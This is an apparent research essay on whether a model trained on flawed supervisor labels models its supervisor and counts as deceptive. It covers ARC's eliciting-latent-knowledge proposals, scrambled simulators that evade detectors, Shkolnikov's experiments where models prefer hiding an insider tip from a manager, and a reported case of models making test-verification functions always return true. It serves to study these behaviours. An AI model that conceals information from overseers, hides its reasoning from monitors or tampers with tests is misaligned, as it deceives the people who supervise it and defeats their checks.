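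Some proposals try to detect a human simulator by testing whether it helps with other predictions about people, as it should if it contains the human's way of reasoning. A researcher could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal states, measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a known predictor of people. Training would then penalise reporters that are useful in these ways. The tests need some human behaviour other than the training answers, such as what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they say they are.

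Another entry aimed for "mind-blindness". It would train a separate network to simulate the human and a detector to predict that network's internal states from the reporter's. It would then train the reporter to answer correctly while making the detector fail. The goal would be a reporter that contains nothing revealing what a human is thinking, which is a stricter requirement than predicting people badly.

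The direct translator might fail this test too. It also fills in the human's variables, and because the human's beliefs are mostly true on the training cases, its values would mostly match the simulator's. A detector could therefore predict the human's beliefs from an honest reporter. The penalty would have to rely on cases where the human's beliefs are false, and people cannot supply the truth in those cases.

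Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. This is meant to favor the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last.

Suppose the predictor works through events in 60 steps. The robber hacks the camera at step 10 and takes the diamond at step 40. An honest reporter has to read up to step 40, and a simulator that waits for the full video reads all 60, so the penalty favors the honest reporter. But the hack at step 10 guarantees that the human will see a diamond, whatever happens later. A reporter that stops there and answers "yes" gets a smaller penalty than either.

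The rule student takes the same shortcut on long answers, so penalizing students for how much they read would favor the rule student over one that works out the truth.

The contest produced variations on this penalty, and the Alignment Research Center found counterexamples to each of them:

| Restriction on the reporter | Why the simulator could survive it |
|---|---|
| Reads a small, fixed part of the predictor | The predictor may store a given fact in no fixed place, so honest reporters fail too |
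| Chooses what to read, but pays for it | The human's belief may take less reading to settle than the truth |
| Reads a random part | Any part that is enough to translate may also be enough to simulate |
| Reads a compressed summary | The best summary may record what the human would believe |

The center doubted that the last of these tricks was always computationally feasible, and thought compression would make a dishonest reporter's job harder. These restrictions concern where the reporter gets its information, so they do not depend on finding a model of the human inside the reporter.

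### The scrambled simulator

The proposals that do depend on finding such a model share a counterexample. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to any other task. The Alignment Research Center's extreme case is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so that if two equally large programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled program came from. In 2022 the center wrote that this was widely considered plausible, and that much simpler scrambling would defeat the concrete proposals.

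A simple version can be built from the rule student. Suppose the student notes whether an answer contains an odd number of the letter "e". It stores two copies of this note in different places, reversing the second copy if the answer is long. Each copy is a "yes" for about half of the long answers and half of the short ones, so neither alone reveals anything about length. The student accepts the answer if the copies differ and checks it if they match, so its labels stay the same. A researcher who thought of comparing the two copies would recover the length, but stronger scrambling could make that search hopeless.

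Now suppose that training minimises a reporter's size plus a penalty for being useful in predicting people, and that all the reporters fit the training answers. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Reporter | Size | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Plain simulator | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Scrambled simulator | 300 | 0 | 300 |

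The penalty works against the plain simulator but fails against the scrambled one if simulating a human and scrambling the result together take less computation than translating. Undoing the scrambling may also take more work than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case having the reporter would not help to build a predictor of people.

Scrambling the simulator doesn't affect whether it meets the encoding criterion. Its answers stay the same, so a reader who knows the truth can learn as much about the human's blind spots from the scrambled simulator as from the plain one. But on the training cases, the simulator and the direct translator also get the same result under this criterion, so it can't help choose between them during training.

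The separate-variable criterion works less well. If it requires a state that researchers can find, change and reuse, the scrambled simulator does not count as a model of the human, even though it misreports the same thefts as the plain one. If it requires only that such a state exist under some re-description of the network, however complicated, the scrambled simulator may qualify, but so may almost any large network. Failing to find a model of the supervisor is therefore weak evidence that a student will report what the supervisor cannot see.

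Intervening on a model's internal state can also give misleading evidence about what the model represents. One contest proposal was to change the predictor's state as little as possible until the reporter changed its answer to a question, rerun the computations that depend on that state, and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers now made sense. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the state for interference and, if it finds any, treats the change as a coded description of an imaginary situation and answers as a human would if told about that situation. Its answers are consistent, but they don't reveal what the predictor represents. Similarly, a researcher who changed a supposed competence variable in a student could in principle get the predicted labels even if the variable didn't represent competence.

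These counterexamples are worst cases by design, because the center rejects a strategy as soon as anyone can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. They don't establish that ordinary training would produce scrambled reporters. But penalizing detectable models does favor any simulator that the detector misses, and how easily training would find one is an empirical question.

### Reporters in practice

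No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reporter on a predictor's internal states using human answers and then checked whether the reporter had learned to simulate the human. Several come close to doing one part of this.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's internal states, which is what a reporter does. But the training questions, such as which words came before or after a given point in a text, have known answers, so the oracle has no fallible supervisor to imitate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that, after further training, fail to report particular concepts even when those concepts are present in the states they read. The concepts these oracles miss need not be ones that a human would miss.

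Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then tested ways to uncover the word. The model withheld the word because it was trained to, not because it was copying what a human would believe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that uses one form of sentence for facts and another for what a person would say, so a user can ask for the fact. This works only for knowledge the system can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the design does not fully solve the problem.

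*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest case of a trained student that responds to its supervisor's weaknesses, although it involves no predictor. It resembles a contest proposal to label each training answer with the quality of the evaluator who gave it, then ask for the answers of a better evaluator than any in the data. The Alignment Research Center worried that the student would learn how the data was produced at each level of quality, and behave badly at a level that never occurred in the data.

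Harris and colleagues had a language model with 7 billion parameters judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. The prompt described this suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, lower than any in training.

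| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine different outcomes, since the model learned to follow the descriptions in six of the nine training runs where they were correct and stayed as agreeable as the original model in the other three. In a second experiment, models trained on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, wrote more even-handedly when asked for unbiased work than models trained without the labels (64.8% against 49.8%). The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

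In the arithmetic task, truthful answers earned more reward than agreement whenever *s* was below 1, so part of the training already rewarded honesty under strict evaluators. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, not discover the truth despite an evaluator who always made the same errors. It also read the evaluator's weakness from the prompt instead of inferring it from the labels. A rule such as "agree if the evaluator is suggestible, otherwise do the sum" would produce the improvement. Harris and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results do not show whether the models in the successful runs have an internal state for the evaluator's reliability that they could use for anything else.

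## What each criterion implies for calling a student deceptive

Each of the three students accepts the twenty wrong long answers, so anyone who trusts its grades will hold twenty false beliefs. Whether the student has deceived them depends on what deception requires besides a false belief. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about this, and only some of their accounts require the deceiver to have a model of its victim.

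### Intending a false belief

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief while knowing or believing that it is false. Dictionaries define it more broadly, as causing someone to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that this is too broad, because a white object would deceive people whenever it looked red in a certain light, and people could deceive each other by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him.

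The supervisor already thinks the wrong long answers are right, so a student's grade cannot give it that belief. The grade could still keep the supervisor from discovering the mistake, and several philosophers count intentionally prolonging a false belief as deception.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone with no opinion on a claim can deceive others about it. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael hasn't deceived her, because he doesn't believe that the bridge is dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, so under it Michael has deceived her. The rule student is like Michael when it judges long answers, since it accepts them without checking, whereas the two-part student has worked out which of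 them are wrong.

Both definitions still require an intention. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an agent can intentionally cause false beliefs in others only if it understands that others can have them. This requires a model of what the victim believes, but not of where the victim's judgment fails. A child can lie about having brushed their teeth without knowing whether a parent will check the toothbrush. Knowing what the parent checks would help the child choose which lies to tell, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for lying.

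### Intention as the reason for a choice

In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI agents in a way that does not depend on reading an agent's internal states. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) summarise it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives a target T about a claim φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T to make some decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
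3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues define intention and belief by behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that some alternative policy would suit it just as well if something else guaranteed the outcome. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it has observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false.

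A student that trains on stored labels fails the test for intention. It earns credit for matching a label that the supervisor wrote before the student produced anything. Suppose the supervisor were guaranteed to approve a certain wrong long answer. The student would still lose credit for rejecting it, so the student does not accept the answer in order to get the supervisor's approval. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over, and the student cannot influence a label that already exists.

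The result is different if the student writes the answers and is rewarded whenever the supervisor approves one. Suppose long wrong answers are easier to write than right ones and are approved just as often. If approval were guaranteed whatever the student wrote, it would have no reason to prefer long wrong answers to anything else equally easy to write. The student therefore writes them to get approval, which means it intentionally causes the supervisor's decision. If the supervisor believes the answers and the student does not, the student deceives the supervisor.

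The condition on belief gives a less clear result. All three students accept every long answer, so their labels do not show whether they believe a given one is right. A student with no belief about φ still meets Ward and colleagues' third condition, which requires only that it not believe φ. Starace and colleagues' stricter version for algorithms requires that the algorithm would behave differently if φ were true. None of the students would label a long answer differently, not even the two-part student when it has worked out that the answer is wrong. A researcher would have to look inside that student, or ask it a different question, to find out that it knows the answer is wrong.

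This account requires something like a model, because the agent's choices must depend on how the target will react. That dependence can be purely behavioural, so an agent could meet the encoding criterion and count as deceptive without a separate variable.

### Systematic false beliefs

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception without mentioning intention, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals, and think that whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human matters more for risk. Their examples include Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding. But they also include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because the models learned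 to imitate text that contains them.

If imitating text counts as pursuing an outcome other than the truth, imitating labels should too. All three students then deceive whoever relies on their grades, even if they have no model of those people.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system misleads anyone. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Someone who reads only that announcement would call the system deceitful, but the coin tosses determined its words, regardless of their effect on the user.

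Under Christian Tarsney's 2025 account, which Thormann (2026) discusses in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move its audience further from what they would believe under "semi-ideal conditions", with all the available relevant information and enough time to think about it. The speaker needs no model of the audience, no aim and no particular history.

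The students' acceptances of wrong long answers are therefore deceptive to a newcomer who had no opinion about the answers. They may not be deceptive to the supervisor, who already accepts the same answers and so may not move further from the truth. The supervisor's own labels would also be deceptive to the newcomer, even though the supervisor made an honest mistake.

Auditors have reason to prefer accounts like these because a transcript cannot establish intent. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats deception in a conversation as a misrepresentation serious enough to affect the user's understanding or decisions. Auditors using it compare the transcript with reference material and draw no conclusion about intent.

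### Mimicry and the history of a trait

Biologists need a definition of deception that covers animals without intentions but doesn't count every error. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give the example of female *Photuris* fireflies, which copy the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Another example is a caterpillar whose rear end resembles a snake's face, so a bird may mistake it for a predator.

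The caterpillar's pattern works because of how birds see and what they fear, but the caterpillar represents neither. A biologist who knew how the pattern evolved could still learn something about birds from it. In that sense the pattern encodes facts about the birds it fools, much as the rule student's labels encode facts about its supervisor.

Artiga and Paternotte define a state as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping another organism from acquiring some information, and it performs that function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

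This criterion separates deception from error without mentioning intentions. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin may also give the call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator. The mistaken call also misinforms the others, but it is not deceptive, since monkeys make such calls only because the calls have been accurate often enough.

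Artiga and Paternotte also reject the common view that deception must benefit the deceiver and harm the victim, since people tell white lies that do neither. The later *Deception as Mimicry* defends the functional theory against objections. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animals, because researchers have not settled whether language models have intentions.

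For a student, training plays the role of natural selection. A student trained on stored labels accepts long answers because "accept" matched the labels. Nobody read its outputs during training, so misleading people cannot explain the habit, and its mistakes resemble the capuchin's false alarm. If a student instead learned to write long wrong answers because they won the supervisor's approval, misleading the supervisor does explain the habit. That student resembles the caterpillar. It exploits a weakness in the supervisor's judgment, and it can do so without representing that weakness internally.

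### Strategic deception

Thormann objects that purely behavioural accounts cannot separate deception from error. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. A user asks whether there is one, and the model says yes and links to a forum post. On Tarsney's account, this answer is deceptive. Dung (2025) gives a similar account in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, on which an entity can deceive if it causes false beliefs because they serve its goals. The model could meet this condition if one describes it as having the goal of pleasing users. But Thormann considers the answer an error because it agrees with the model's own representation of the facts. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney and Dung did not offer these accounts as definitions of strategic deception.

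Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of beliefs and desires, which are states that together cause behaviour that tends to satisfy the desire if the belief is true. These states must also combine freely, so that changing the belief or the desire changes the behaviour. A thermostat with an adjustable target qualifies because it responds to both the temperature and the setting. An animal that automatically plays dead whenever it detects a predator does not. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe something false, represents that thing as false, and acts as it does because it wants them to believe it and represents its behaviour as a way to achieve this.

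Of these accounts, Thormann's most clearly requires an internal model of the victim, since the deceiver needs states that track what others believe. This requirement resembles the separate-variable criterion, but the variable has different content. The two-part student's truth and competence variables together determine what the supervisor will conclude, but the student has no state that works like a desire for the supervisor to be wrong.

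Not everyone expects beliefs to appear as separate internal states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* allows that a mental state such as a belief may not correspond to a single variable. If it doesn't, a strategic deceiver might have no single state that a researcher could overwrite.

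### The verdict on each student

Suppose the three students trained only on the stored labels, and a newcomer now relies on their grades. The table shows whether each account counts the students as deceptive, with a separate verdict for each of the two criteria where the account requires a model.

| What deception requires | Criterion for a model | Table student | Rule student | Two-part student |
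|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending a false belief (traditional) | Encoding | No: it encodes the mistakes on the hundred answers but intends nothing | No: it also encodes the mistakes on new long answers but intends nothing | No: it encodes the same mistakes but intends nothing |
| Intending a false belief (traditional) | Separate variable | No: it has neither a model nor an intention | No: it represents only length and has no intention | No: it has a model of competence but no intention |
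| Choosing a policy because of the target's decision (Ward) | Either | No: it returns what it stored | No: it accepts long answers because that matched the labels | No: it reverses the truth because that matched the labels |
| Systematic false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth (Park) | Neither needed | Yes, on the hundred answers: its stored errors mislead, and it learned to match labels | Yes: the same applies, and it also misleads on new long answers | Yes: it knows the truth but still learned to match labels |
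| A function of misinforming (Artiga and Paternotte) | Neither needed | No: it stores labels because they matched | No: misleading people played no part in how it learned its rule | No: misleading people played no part in how it learned to reverse the truth |
| Moving the audience away from the truth (Tarsney) | Neither needed | Yes, on the hundred answers: a trusting newcomer accepts its errors | Yes: the newcomer also accepts its errors on new long answers | Yes: its labels have the same effect |
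| A desire that the target be wrong (Thormann) | Separate variable, by definition | No: it has no state for truth or for what others believe | No: it has no state for truth on long answers | No: it has states for truth and competence, but no such desire |

The choice of criterion changes some of the reasons for calling a student deceptive or not, but it doesn't change the verdict under any account of deception. Even the two-part student, which has the most detailed model of its supervisor, isn't deceptive under accounts that require an aim or a selection history. Every student is deceptive under accounts that require neither, however it works. A model of the supervisor is therefore at most a necessary condition for deception.

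The criterion starts to matter once the errors serve a purpose. Suppose all the students had learned to write long wrong answers because the supervisor approved them. Ward and colleagues' account would count any student that chose its policy for the sake of approval as deceptive, and Artiga and Paternotte's would count all of them. The traditional account would depend on what it takes to intend a false belief. If the student's behaviour is enough to show that it takes the supervisor's beliefs into account, even a rule-follower would be a deceiver under the encoding criterion, but if the student needs an internal state that represents those beliefs, the rule-follower is only a mimic.

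### From fitting to deceiving, step by step

The case for calling a student deceptive because it fits its supervisor runs as follows:

1. The student errs only where the supervisor is blind.
2. So the student encodes the blind spot.
3. So the student knows the blind spot.
4. So the student deceives the supervisor.

Yang and colleagues reason similarly. They argue that a student forced to lose some accuracy should lose it first on cases that neither model knows and last on cases that only the student knows, because the student is sure of those and its supervisor cannot catch the errors. Losses there therefore look suspicious. The premise that students err only on cases that they alone know is an idealisation, though, since a deception score of 0.5 means that half of the lost cases lie elsewhere.

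The premise is true of all three students in the example, and their errors did not arise by chance. If a student's twenty errors fell at random among the hundred answers, the probability that all of them would be on long answers would be about one in four billion. Something about the supervisor must explain the pattern, but the supervisor's labels are enough to explain it.

A student that errs only in the supervisor's blind spot may not encode that blind spot. For example, a student that grades 99 answers correctly and accepts one wrong long answer errs only where the supervisor is blind, but a reader with the true answers could recover only one of the supervisor's twenty mistakes from it. Concluding that the student encodes the blind spot requires the stronger premise that it errs wherever the supervisor does. With that premise, both the encoding criterion and the separate-variable criterion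 allow the conclusion, but such encoding does not count as modeling under the separate-variable criterion.

Saying that a student "knows" what it encodes requires a theory of knowledge, or at least of belief. Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, which Park and colleagues describe, comes closest to the encoding criterion. On this theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Suppose the rule student wants to match the supervisor. Accepting every long answer would satisfy that desire in a world where the supervisor accepts every long answer, so the student believes that the supervisor does. But accepting them would work equally well if the supervisor accepted them because they were all correct. The student's disposition supports attributing to it a belief about the supervisor's verdicts, but not a belief that the supervisor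 is blind.

Park and colleagues contrast this with representational theories such as Jerry Fodor's. Fodor requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly behave as everyday psychology expects beliefs to behave. The separate-variable criterion shares the first two requirements. It blocks the step for the table student and the rule student. It allows a limited version of the step for the two-part student, whose competence variable has only one use and so falls short of everyday knowledge.

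Saying that a model "knows" what its supervisor doesn't can claim more than the model's behaviour shows. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a strong model notices during training that its supervisor does not recognize amphetamine as a drug, infers that the supervisor won't recognize methamphetamine either, and misbehaves on questions about methamphetamine. The same behaviour could arise without any inference about the supervisor. Networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, so a wrong label on a question about one drug can easily change a network's answers about a similar one.

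The last step, calling the student deceptive, doesn't follow under either criterion. A driving instructor knows where a learner forgets to look and uses that knowledge to prevent accidents. The two-part student's competence variable could likewise be used to send the twenty mislabeled answers to a second reader. Whether the student deceives anyone depends on what it uses the variable for, or on why training produced its errors, and the first three steps cover neither.

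### Misgeneralization as deception

Critics of the encoding criterion may object that it counts ordinary *misgeneralization* as deception. A network misgeneralizes when it learns a rule that works on its training data but gives wrong results on new inputs. If encoding a labeler's weakness amounted to exploiting it, an image network that learned from careless labels to label some cats as objects would be deceiving its labeler.

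The objection succeeds against anyone who infers deception from encoding alone, but it doesn't count against the criterion, which only defines when a student models its supervisor. Misgeneralization is deceptive only if deception requires neither an aim nor a suitable history. On that account, it would be deceptive even if the student had no model of its supervisor, and the careless labels that the network copies would be deceptive too.

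A behavioural account of deception can include tests that exclude simple errors. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, suggest three signs that a false output is part of a strategy. The output becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes the audience's beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the system. The survey classifies fabricated references that happen to please a user as errors, because the benefit is accidental.

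The rule student's errors recur reliably, but the student gains nothing from anyone's reaction to them, so they fail the other two tests. The student that writes answers for approval could show all three signs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses a similar test for strategic deception. The system must be able to give true answers when it has an incentive to, and must selectively give false ones when they benefit it. A researcher could apply this test by rewarding accuracy on a batch of long answers and checking whether the errors disappear. An agent that didn't know the answers would keep making errors.

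The tests require a researcher to identify what benefits the system. A defender of Park and colleagues' broader definition could reply that users need protection from systematic falsehoods whether or not they benefit anyone. That is a good reason to regulate or correct the systems, but a student that cheats and a student trained on bad labels may still need different explanations and remedies.

### Harmful habits with no model left

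The opposite worry is that the separate-variable criterion excuses a harmful policy once training has turned a calculation into a habit. Suppose two students each answer a hundred questions for a supervisor's approval, and on twenty of them both write a long wrong answer, which the supervisor approves. Student A works out, for each answer, whether the supervisor could find the mistake. Student B once did the same, but after much more training it only follows the rule "when a question is hard, write a long answer". It seems arbitrary to blame A and excuse B when both got twenty wrong answers approved.

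One reply is that student B can be deceptive without modelling the supervisor. It has its habit because the habit misled the supervisor, so Artiga and Paternotte's account still counts it as deceptive. Thormann would not call the deception strategic if the habit had become as inflexible as playing dead, but it could still be deception of another form. The separate-variable criterion then determines only what kind of deceiver student B is. Supporters of the criterion should accept this limit, because otherwise well-practised deception would look innocent under the criterion. A scrambled simulator could also hide its variable from a researcher while still using it.

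The reply also says the distinction is worth making because the two students, though equally harmful while the supervisor stays the same, will behave differently when it improves. Suppose the supervisor gets a tool that finds every mistake in a long answer but approves anything laid out as a table, and both students read about this. Student B keeps writing long answers, and the supervisor now rejects all twenty wrong ones. Student A can switch to tables and still win approval for all twenty. Better supervision therefore exposes B's errors, but A can keep getting wrong answers approved, at least until the supervisor has no blind spot left.

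Of the students trained only on labels, only a two-part student whose variable responds to news about the supervisor, the kind a transfer test is meant to find, would move its errors in this way. This would not prove that the student has an aim, because a student that only predicts its supervisor's verdicts would do the same. To tell the two apart, a researcher could adapt Ward and colleagues' test for intention by telling the student that the supervisor will approve every answer in a batch, whatever grade the student gives, and offering a small reward for accuracy. A student that misgraded answers to get them approved would no longer have a reason to misgrade them, while one that had only learned to repeat the supervisor's verdicts might go on accepting the wrong answers.

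### Changing what the listener knows

Shkolnikov ran a related experiment on two openly available language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, a trading system that had received a tip about a merger before it was public and had traded on it. The model then had to report to a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In one version, the prompt stated that Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond the report. In the other, Amy had already seen the tip. The payoff was the same whichever answer the model gave.

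| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preference for concealment when Amy did not know, all questions | 33 points | 13 points |
| Positively worded questions | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negatively worded questions | 8 points | 1 point |

The figures are percentage points, measured on the models' preferences before they chose an answer. Both models leaned further towards hiding the tip when hiding it could still mislead Amy. This is direct evidence that what a listener knows can influence a model's preference for a false answer. Neither the rule student nor the coin-tossing system could show this. But the effect depended heavily on the wording, and a follow-up that varied the description of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

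The models' aim was harder to establish. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns and varied whether hiding the tip would save or forfeit the gains. If the models had been pursuing that objective, it should have made them less willing to hide the tip when hiding it cost money. Instead, the objective increased concealment in both cases, for example by 12 and 3 points for Gemma on positively worded questions. Some of these conditions failed checks on whether the models had taken in the payoff, so Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

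In another experiment, an objective and a motive for concealment raised the preference for concealment much less than an explicit instruction on how to conceal, which added a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective to belong to the model itself, as opposed to its prompt or its training data. On the less demanding functional account, it doesn't matter whether the objective is the model's own, because a caterpillar's markings are deceptive even though the caterpillar has no objective.

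These experiments show that a language model can use information about what a listener knows, an ability that fitting labels does not require. The prompts stated what Amy knew, so the models did not have to learn her blind spots from her mistakes. The experiments therefore do not show that training on a flawed supervisor's labels would give a model such information.

### When a model writes about its grader

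Some models have written down how they plan to get past a check. Chen, Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which models tampered with unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to pass coding evaluations. In one published example, the model's written reasoning includes the option of making a verification function always return "true" instead of doing the analysis the task required. The plan makes sense only because the tests rely on that function and would not detect the missing analysis.

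Unlike in a pattern of errors, the model here describes the check's weakness in words before it acts, as part of a plan to exploit it. The model reads its own reasoning as it continues, so this description is an intermediate state that researchers can find and change. They could delete it, or replace it with a statement that the tests examine the analysis directly, and see whether the model still cheats. If the cheating stopped, the description would meet much of the separate-variable criterion, although the variable would be in the text and not in the network's internal activity. The variable would also be tied to an aim, which the two-part student lacks.

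Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence. Chen, Fang and colleagues note that researchers have not established whether it reflects genuine intentions. It can mislead, as in Shkolnikov's experiments, where models that had made a random choice and then had to explain it gave reasons for whatever they had chosen. A plan written before the action is less open to this problem, but it may not cause the action. The absence of a written plan shows even less, since monitoring models can encourage them to deceive the monitor, as Chen, Fang and colleagues also note.

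The grader in these coding tasks was also a program, so the model could discover its weakness by reading code. A student trained on labels has to infer its supervisor's weakness from the labels, and its outputs may be single words that leave no room for a plan. The transcript shows that a model can represent what a grader fails to check and act on it, but it gives no reason to attribute the same representation to a student whose only suspicious behaviour is repeating its supervisor's mistakes.
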